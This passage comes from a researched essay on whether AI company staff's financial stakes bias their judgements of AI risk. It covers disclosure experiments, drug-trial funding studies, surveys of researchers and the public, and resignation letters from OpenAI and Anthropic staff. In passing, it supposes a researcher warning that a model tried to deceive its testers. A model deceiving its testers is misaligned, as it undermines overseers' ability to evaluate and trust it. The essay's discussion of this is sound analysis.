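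Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested values $4 higher than those whose conflict was hidden. Listeners discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, and that increase could have been chance. With disclosure, their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because people tended to underestimate the jars' value and the inflated advice offset this. Individual guesses were more scattered, and their average error was higher. Listeners also earned less, though the fall was just short of statistical significance.

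Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or they may feel that a listener who has been warned can look after themselves. This is mostly exaggeration and not bias in the sense used here, because the advisers' private estimates barely changed. With disclosure, the average adviser suggested a figure $7 higher than their own estimate. The coin-jar advisers mainly misled other people, unlike the appraisers of E-Settle, who had deceived themselves.

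A second study, with 261 people, replaced the coins with four real houses in Pittsburgh, whose sale prices averaged about $190,000. Listeners had useful information of their own and kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to copy out any disclosure by hand for them to read. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000. Cain reports that this time listeners significantly discounted advice that came with a disclosure.

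Later work supports the finding about advisers more strongly than the finding about listeners. A direct replication of the house-price study again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little sign that it made listeners' guesses higher or less accurate. Disclosure was shown to leave listeners with less money only when the data from both studies were combined.

The effect of disclosure on advisers also depends on the setting. A series of studies in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosing a conflict reminded advisers of whatever norm they thought applied. This could reduce bias if they thought the norm was to put clients first, and increase it if they thought everyone looked after themselves. Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps when listeners learn how good the advice was and advisers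 have a reputation to build. But *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) presents its results as further evidence of perverse effects from disclosure.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's interest could trust the advice less and yet feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would deny the adviser something they knew the adviser wanted. Someone reading an AI researcher's blog post probably doesn't feel this strongly, but a patient facing a doctor may, and so might a colleague of the researcher or an official who is friendly with them.

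### How audiences react to the label

Listeners correct too little partly because they find it hard to put aside a number or claim they have heard. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Before answering, each student saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference, even though students could tell from them which way to correct.

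Doctors in a well-known trial behaved differently. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues sent American specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented drug trials. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, the summaries varied independently in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the American government's medical research agency) or nobody as the funder. Each doctor read three summaries. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 269 of the 503 doctors approached took part.

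The doctors recognised good methods and trusted them more, but they also trusted trials less when a company had funded them. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial than after one with no stated funder, and half as willing to prescribe it as after an NIH-funded trial. Company funding had nearly as large an effect as weak methods, since the doctors were 36% less likely to prescribe after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one. Company funding reduced their willingness to prescribe whether or not the trial was rigorous.

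Kesselheim worried that such scepticism would slow the adoption of good treatments. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, replied that the doctors might be rational. A summary shows how many patients took part and whether the trial was blinded, but not whether the company withheld data, left an earlier failed trial unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If company trials have more of these hidden faults, a reader should trust them less even when the visible methods are excellent. The blog added that examples of such faults do not prove that they are more common in company research, or show how much a doctor should discount that research.

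In other experiments, doctors have ignored the funding label. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. On a ten-point scale, they rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 when the summary said a company had funded it and 4.76 when it mentioned no such funding, a difference that could well be chance. These ratings did not reflect the psychiatrists' general belief that a drug company can influence a study's results, a statement they strongly agreed with, at an average of 8.0 out of 10.

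The psychiatrists rated trials as less credible when the new drug proved better than the old one (4.29) than when it proved no better (5.10). The gap was about the same whoever had funded the trial. A careful reader would have made the gap wider for the company's trials, because a company that reports its own drug's failure is acting against its own interest.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) found that disclosing company funding and authors' financial ties had no large effect on 354 French general practitioners' confidence in treatment trials' conclusions. The study used summaries of 75 real company-funded trials, all favourable to the drug. Some doctors saw no mention of the funder, some saw the company's name, and some also saw which authors worked for the company or had other financial ties to it. Confidence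 was 0.4 points out of 10 lower in the last group than in the first, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it may have missed a small or moderate one.

The most realistic test took place at a working journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which from 2014 to 2018 sent authors' declarations of interest to roughly half of its peer reviewers and withheld them from the rest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) analysed the work of 838 reviewers. Those who saw the declarations gave papers an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. Even papers whose authors had declared a conflict scored no lower when the reviewer knew about it. The reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them,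 but when the researchers asked what score they would have given in the other group, they named practically the same one.

John and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found more scepticism because a doctor who reads several summaries in a row, each with a different funder, notices the funder and can guess what the experiment is about. Clinicians also know that they are supposed to distrust company research. The explanation fits the results, since Kesselheim's doctors read three summaries each, while the Dutch and French doctors read one and the journal's reviewers had a whole paper to occupy them. So people may discount heavily when a stake is pointed out to them and hardly at all when it appears in small print. The stake was the main subject of the public quarrel over AI companies' motives in autumn 2026, but an ordinary technical report gives the authors' employer only in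 a line under the title.

### How biased company-funded research really is

Whether Kesselheim's doctors overreacted depends on how much funding distorts real trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies. It drew on 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

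Trials sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other trials (margin of error 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of other trials had favourable results, about 64% of manufacturer-sponsored trials would. Conclusions also agreed with the results less often in manufacturer-sponsored papers, though only six studies had looked at this.

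Even if bias caused the entire difference, about four in five of the favourable company results would also have been favourable under independent funding (1/1.27 = 0.79), so a reader who threw out every company trial would lose a good deal of sound evidence. Part of the difference may have a cause other than bias, since companies choose which drugs to test and may pay for trials mainly when they already expect success. Sponsors were not assigned at random, so the ratio less clearly measures bias than the gap between the E-Settle agents does.

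The reviewers could not explain the difference by the faults on standard checklists, such as poor blinding. This supports the doctors who marked down rigorous and weak trials alike, since a bias that doesn't show in the reported methods will be present in both. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect "these subtle but systematic biases". Outside readers of an AI company's safety report have the same problem, because they can't see which tests the company left out.

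Medicine also provides a rough comparison between employees and other researchers. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with at least one author from industry, and in 78.8% of those with none. Employment may have caused some of that gap. But companies may also assign their own staff to their most promising drugs, and trials funded by a company alone had a similarly high rate of favourable results, so the effect of employment is hard to isolate. Successful trials are also probably overrepresented among the most cited.

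### From coin jars to AI companies

The E-Settle agents' failure to correct for their own role is the finding that applies most directly to AI staff. An AI researcher who says "I know I have equity, and I have corrected for it" is making the same kind of self-assessment. Bias also entered the auditors' judgements in cases where the rules gave no clear answer. AI safety tests can also lack a clear answer, such as when a model helps with four steps of a dangerous task and fails at the fifth.

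The size of the effects does not carry over to AI company staff. The volunteers spent about an hour in their roles and stood to gain a few dollars, whereas an AI company employee may spend years in the job and hold shares worth millions, which suggests a larger bias. But AI staff have colleagues who check their work and, in some cases, outside evaluators, and the volunteers had neither. The experiments justify assuming that insiders lean towards the convenient conclusion, but not any particular estimate of how often they do.

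AI staff also chose their employer, whereas the appraisers in the laboratory were assigned clients at random. Some people join a safety team because they already think AI is dangerous, and others join an AI company because they think it isn't. If insiders and outsiders disagree about risk, part of the disagreement will come from who joins and stays (a selection effect) rather than from what the job does to them. Random assignment rules out this effect in the laboratory.

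AI company staff who assess catastrophic risk also get less feedback than doctors or auditors. A doctor who trusts a bad drug may see patients fail to recover, and an auditor who approves false accounts may see the company go bankrupt. A forecast that AI will or won't cause an unprecedented catastrophe can't be tested early in this way, so an insider can hold a biased view for years without any result contradicting it. Feedback alone is not enough, however. Cain's students learned the true value of the jar after each of the last three rounds and did no better, though three rounds are few. Listeners can still track the accuracy of an insider's short-term claims, such as a prediction that a model will pass a certain test by spring.

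These findings are hardest to apply to AI because readers of a warning from an AI company's employee don't know which way to correct for the employee's bias. Cain's listeners knew that their adviser wanted a high guess, and Kesselheim's doctors knew that a drug company wants its drug to work. An experiment on AI warnings would therefore have to vary the message as well as the employer. Some readers would see an alarming paragraph and others a reassuring one, signed either by a researcher at an AI company or by a university researcher with the same expertise and access to the models. If the experiment instead compared an AI company's engineer with a journalist, readers might trust the engineer more for knowing the subject and less for having a stake, and the two reactions could cancel out.

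## Surveys of insiders, other researchers and the public

A survey can compare how people inside and outside the AI industry answer the same question about risk. Unlike the volunteers whom experimenters assigned to the buyer or seller of E-Settle, researchers can't be assigned to AI companies at random. But if a stake in AI leads people to play down its risks, industry researchers should give lower estimates than academics.

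### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15%, or 2,778 researchers, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of participants, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

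One version of the question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that reused the question. Other respondents were randomly assigned slightly different versions, which had median answers of 5% or 10%.

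AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that industry and academic respondents each gave a median of at least 5%. Grace made this comparison to see whether people who recognised AI Impacts, which has ties to the AI safety community, had pushed the figure up. It is also relevant to conflicts of interest, because it gives no sign that industry researchers as a group dismiss the danger.

However, comparing medians can miss a difference between groups. If 40% of people in one group answer 1%, 20% answer 5% and 40% answer 10%, the median is 5% and the mean is 5.4%. In a second group where the top 40% answer 50% instead, the median is still 5% but the mean is 21.4%. The gap between the actual median and mean suggests that a minority of researchers gave very high answers, and comparing medians doesn't show whether that minority was larger in universities or in companies.

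"Industry" is also a much wider group than insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It includes any company researcher who publishes, even at banks, chip makers and small software firms, and most of these people own no shares in a frontier lab. Suppose one industry respondent in ten works at a frontier lab and all of them answer zero. The industry median would then be the answer 44% of the way up the ranking of everyone else. AI Impacts worked through a similar case, in which the least worried researchers had dropped out of the survey, and found that the answer 45% of the way up its own ranking was still 5%. So the industry median could well stay at 5% even if every insider answered zero. AI Impacts found its sample through publications, so it would not have invited insiders whose employers keep their work secret.

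Worried researchers might also have been more eager to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines was also 5%. This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the headline figure, but it doesn't show whether the insiders who answered were typical.

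AI Impacts has its own conflict of interest, because its funders might like alarming results. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to the respondents. Readers don't have to rely on this reply, because AI Impacts publishes its survey questions and open-source code for a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

Scott Alexander cited the 2024 round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in defence of the warnings. Over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. That share is near the top of the range for 2023, so it could reflect either growing worry or the choice of wording. Like the earlier rounds, the survey can't show whether holding equity in a frontier lab raises or lowers concern.

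### Comparing researchers by job

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked AI experts what kind of work they did and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 (10%) responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety. The table gives average agreement with five of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

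| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

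Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, as self-interest would predict. But they were less inclined to think that AGI is too distant to worry about or that a dangerous AI could simply be switched off. They also disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, although the delays it causes fall on companies.

These gaps between industry and academia don't mean much, because the averages come from so few people. Every industry average is a whole number divided by 14, and every average for safety researchers is a whole number divided by 7, so the groups almost certainly had 14 and 7 people. Answers to the first statement typically varied by about 1.2 points from person to person. With 14 people in one group and 60 or 70 in the other, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.3 points.

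The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to dismiss in this way, even with seven people. Most of the seven had attended the same AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also hosted the survey. People apply for such a fellowship because they already think AI is dangerous, so we can't learn from their answers how working on safety affects a person's beliefs.

### Interviews with frontier staff

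For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, out of 182 they had invited, about whether AI systems would take over AI research and so improve themselves faster and faster. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. The study separated frontier companies from the rest of industry, and counted only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had left one and nine were academics.

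Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of those who expressed little concern were academics. Staff at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Insiders therefore don't seem to have been calmer than outsiders, although Yampolskiy's comparison with the tobacco industry would suggest that they would be. However, people who believe that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers have reason both to be alarmed and to expect an AI company's shares to rise. Some of the more sceptical interviewees said that labs have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because labs answer to investors.

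The interviewees also gave explanations that don't involve money. A former frontier researcher said that people inside the labs had watched earlier arguments against rapid progress fail one after another. Frontier staff mentioned a selection effect, in which "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. Academics also face pressures besides any money they receive from industry. A PhD student said that anyone who raised such scenarios in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a frontier researcher thought that academics who discussed them might lose funding. Academics without equity are therefore not a neutral standard for measuring insiders' bias.

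The four former insiders were split over how clear the path was. Four people are too few to show whether people become less sure of rapid progress after they leave, and doubters may be more likely to leave in the first place. The sample was also not random, since ten of the 25 interviewees came through other interviewees' recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which probably favoured people who took the subject seriously.

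A far larger number of insiders signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies were equivalent to about one in eight of the people who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a smaller share of the staff of all the companies involved. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their managers or never seen the letter. Signing didn't imply any particular estimate of risk, because someone who thought a catastrophe unlikely could still want those tools to exist.

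### What insiders expect AI to be able to do

The best-documented difference between insiders and other people is in what they expect AI to be able to do. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff thought that by then AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

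These are expectations about AI's capabilities, not its risks. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery may be thinking of a cure for cancer, a new weapon or both. The company also ran the poll of its own employees, and the 1,334 who answered were about a quarter of the roughly 5,300 people it employed that November. The most enthusiastic employees may have been the most likely to reply, but the gap of 52 percentage points is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

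Sacher and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to different expectations of how fast AI would improve. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff evidently had not adopted the convenient belief that AI would transform work without hurting workers.

Experience may explain part of that difference. Among US adults who used AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. But according to the Korean summary, the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. They disagreed about the next four years, a question on which hope, loyalty and staff's private knowledge of unreleased models can have more influence. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic.

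The gap between staff and the general public may owe less to bias than it seems to, because most of the public follows AI less closely. Well-informed people with no job at a lab would be a better comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) comes close to this, with monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists as well as the public. In spring 2026, participants predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, said 2028. They were chosen for accuracy, not for any connection with AI, so their earlier date shows that high expectations don't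 require a stake in the industry.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's early results, writes that the median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. This gap may not show bias in what the executives believed, because it compares questionnaire answers with public statements they made while raising money, and they may have told investors to expect more than they privately did. Summaries of the panel's results also need some care. One said the average expert put the chance of very rapid progress by 2030 at 23%, but a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, argued that this summary had misreported the answers to that question.

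### Whom the public trusts

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and a separate sample of experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs, but both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax.

In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov, with responses weighted to match the census. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. More trusted governments or international bodies, and far more (43%) trusted independent experts. Anthropic paid for the survey but had no obvious reason to want this result, so its sponsorship gives little reason to doubt the finding.

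The 15% figure doesn't measure how heavily the public discounts what insiders say about risk, because trusting a company to make decisions is different from believing its employees. A person who believes an Anthropic researcher's warning that a model tried to deceive its testers might, with good reason, refuse to let Anthropic decide how fast to build AI.

Polls on the danger itself don't settle this either. Many Americans were already alarmed before the warnings of autumn 2026. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, about two-thirds of respondents to another poll saw a moderate risk of this, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could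 destroy humanity* (2026). The difference may not be an effect of the warnings, because "likely" and "moderate risk" are different thresholds, and many people who think something unlikely would still call it a moderate risk.

The public also broadly agrees with the insiders who want to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% chose "too fast", 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five national polls from that year, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. AI researchers seem to lean the same way. More than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier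 development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

People can agree with Amodei about the pace of AI without trusting him. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want". Someone who thinks this way wants a slowdown because they distrust the companies, and would want it just as much if the companies had said there was nothing to worry about.

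### Joining, leaving and changing one's mind

Even a perfect survey of insiders would have trouble showing how the job had changed their beliefs. Suppose researchers outside the companies put the risk of catastrophe at 10% on average. A lab hires people whose average estimate is 16%, because worried researchers apply to its safety team, and after two years among optimistic colleagues their average falls to 10%. A survey would then find that insiders and outsiders agree, and a reader might conclude that working at the lab has no effect, even though it lowered the average by six percentage points. The survey result would be the same if the lab had hired people whose average rose from 4% to 10% as they saw what its models could do.

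A team's average risk estimate can change when someone leaves, even if no one changes their mind. If nine members put the risk at 5% and the tenth puts it at 55%, the average is 10%. When the tenth resigns in protest, the average falls to 5%.

Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. Before a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI, organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Changes to the wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also attributes it to the kind of people who chose to attend. Had the audience been surveyed only after the event, the high estimates could easily have been attributed to the speakers.

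Researchers also influence who is in a survey when they define "expert". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. It defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. People who think those harms are imaginary rarely make a career of studying them, so such a sample will tend to leave them out, whichever sector they work in.

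A panel study could separate the effect of who joins AI companies from the effect of working there. An outside body would survey applicants before the companies made any offers, then ask the same questions each year of those who got jobs, those who were turned down and those who later left. Rejected applicants would provide a comparison, since everyone's views will shift as AI advances. If the average risk estimate fell from 16% to 10% among new employees but from 16% to 15% among narrowly rejected applicants, about five of the six points would probably be due to the job. The outside body would have to keep individual answers from the companies, or applicants would write what they thought recruiters wanted to read.

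The timing of any change in employees' estimates would help to explain it. Anthropic's new staff wait six months for their first equity, so a sudden fall in their estimates around that date would suggest the influence of money, while a slow drift from the first week would suggest the influence of colleagues or new evidence. The effects of colleagues and new evidence are harder to separate, because employees meet their colleagues and the unreleased models at the same time. To separate them, the study would also need to include people who work with the same models but are not employed by the company and hold none of its shares.

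## Testimony from staff who left, stayed or were dismissed

Until someone runs such a panel, readers have to rely on what individual employees say about their companies and their own thinking. Like a medical case report, which describes a single patient, an employee's statement can show that something happens but not how often. To weigh the statement, a reader needs to know what the employee gave up to make it, which interests they kept, and exactly what they claimed.

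### OpenAI's exit terms and Daniel Kokotajlo

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. An exit letter from OpenAI (2024) gave them 60 days to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause, which banned statements meant to harm the company's reputation. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their close family, lawyers and accountants. If they broke either promise, OpenAI could demand the equity back, along with its legal fees. They could still give information to government agencies.

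The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Piper wrote that because of them "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking", which left people guessing about a series of resignations (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit paperwork. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and by his own estimate it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He ultimately kept all of his vested equity. After the terms became public, OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Revokes Decision to Not Pay Former Employees* (2024). It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork,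 as Windows Central reported, and released most former employees from the clauses they had signed. OpenAI said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity, but Gizmodo noted that Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed some of the documents that gave the company the power to do so.

Kokotajlo's refusal is a costly signal, meaning that the personal sacrifice involved makes the act less likely from someone who does not believe what it expresses. The signal's strength depends on the sacrifice he expected when he refused, so OpenAI's later retreat does not weaken it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo recalled expecting one small news story and some sympathy from people in AI safety, and fearing that he would break the law and face a lawsuit.

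Kokotajlo also suggested why others had signed. Some of his friends had not read all the paperwork. Others may have thought such clauses were normal, or reasoned that OpenAI would never dare to enforce them, an argument he and his wife had also found powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI shortly before him, also refused to sign. Aschenbrenner had been there for less than a year and had no vested equity, but OpenAI offered to let him vest some if he signed. As far as Kokotajlo knows, Aschenbrenner never got the equity.

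### What a sacrifice can prove

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million is strong evidence that he meant what he said. He told the podcast that he thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and that he had asked himself how much he would want the extra money afterwards. Giving it up was therefore easier for him than it would have been for a colleague saving for an ordinary retirement. This strengthens the evidence of what he believed, because believers can make such a sacrifice more easily than sceptics, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true.

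Suppose that 30% of employees at a reckless company believe it is reckless, and that 10% of those at a careful company wrongly believe theirs is reckless. Suppose also that only believers would give up a fortune, and that they are equally likely to do so at either company. If a randomly chosen employee gives up a fortune, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.1, or 3, which raises a listener's belief that the company is reckless from 50% to 75%. A sacrifice ten times as large would not raise it further, because the listener is already certain that the employee is sincere.

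Listeners could check what Kokotajlo said about the exit terms by reading the agreement. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also quotes, from the New York Times, his charge that OpenAI staff were "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI. That charge is a judgement about the company's conduct, and his sacrifice supports it only as far as he was in a position to judge.

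### Three resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 after two years of safety work, which included building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter doesn't mention equity. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry, so there was no obvious new employer to influence what he wrote.

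The letter is hard to use as evidence because it doesn't describe any decision in which Anthropic gave way to those pressures. Sharma says he discussed them in more detail in two internal documents, but that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. Outsiders can tell that a respected safety researcher was uneasy, but not whether he had seen a serious failure or the compromises people make in any large organisation.

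Jacob Coxon, who resigned that September, had worked on capabilities, training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic, even though his OpenAI equity gave him a reason to spare it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

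Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This admission makes him more credible, since someone who wanted to damage Anthropic could have claimed to have seen worse. It also means that his resignation is not direct evidence that Anthropic had cut corners. He was worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He saw that pressure first-hand, along with what he called "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought could help people justify pushing ahead.

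Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. He also called for companies to submit to independent assessments, which METR carries out. His new job gave him an interest in that proposal, though he may have chosen the job because he already believed in it.

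Benton also reported that many of his former colleagues were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building" and felt that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. He had worked closely with them, so his account is better evidence of their fear than of how large the risks are.

### Seeing one's own bias after leaving

Shaya Zarkesh gives the most direct testimony about bias. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to use computers, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) admits to not having appreciated "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Motivated reasoning is the habit of finding arguments for a conclusion one already wants to reach.

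The conclusion here was that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh describes a company of altruistic people who believe they are more likely than their competitors to do good, and so have an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead. The less they trust OpenAI and China, the easier it is to justify speeding up. People whose identity depends on doing good also find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh thinks this helps explain why Anthropic went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to pushing towards AI that improves itself.

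Like the hired appraisers of E-Settle, Zarkesh had underestimated the effect of the role. Zarkesh's bias was about how useful Anthropic was and how far its rivals could be trusted, not about whether AI was safe. Someone terrified of AI might hold those beliefs even more strongly. A survey limited to the chance of catastrophe would not detect this bias.

Zarkesh's account of the change could be biased too. Someone who has given up a good job has a reason to conclude that leaving was right. Zarkesh also spent much of the next three months in hundreds of conversations with people in AI safety, employees of other labs and journalists. Those people may have helped Zarkesh see an old bias, or may have replaced it with their own. Changing jobs changes both a person's incentives and the people they talk to, so they can't easily tell which change altered their views.

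Still, the letter doesn't read like an attempt to make Anthropic look bad, since Zarkesh credits the company with valuable safety research, with delaying its next big training run and with moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. The main charges are that Anthropic has sped up the AI race and that its hostility to rivals has made cooperation harder. Readers can check some of the supporting facts, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, but not easily how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic.

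### Staff who agreed and kept their jobs

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that "Jacob is correct here". He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one, according to Stanciuc.

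Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic is only weak evidence that he is insincere. Someone who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous may stay because they think their work reduces the danger, because they think someone worse would replace them, or because they want the money. Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, vouches for him on the grounds that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since "long before there was money to be made" from language models. As with Amodei's early statements, this shows that money did not create the belief, though it could still influence Hubinger's view of what Anthropic should do about it.

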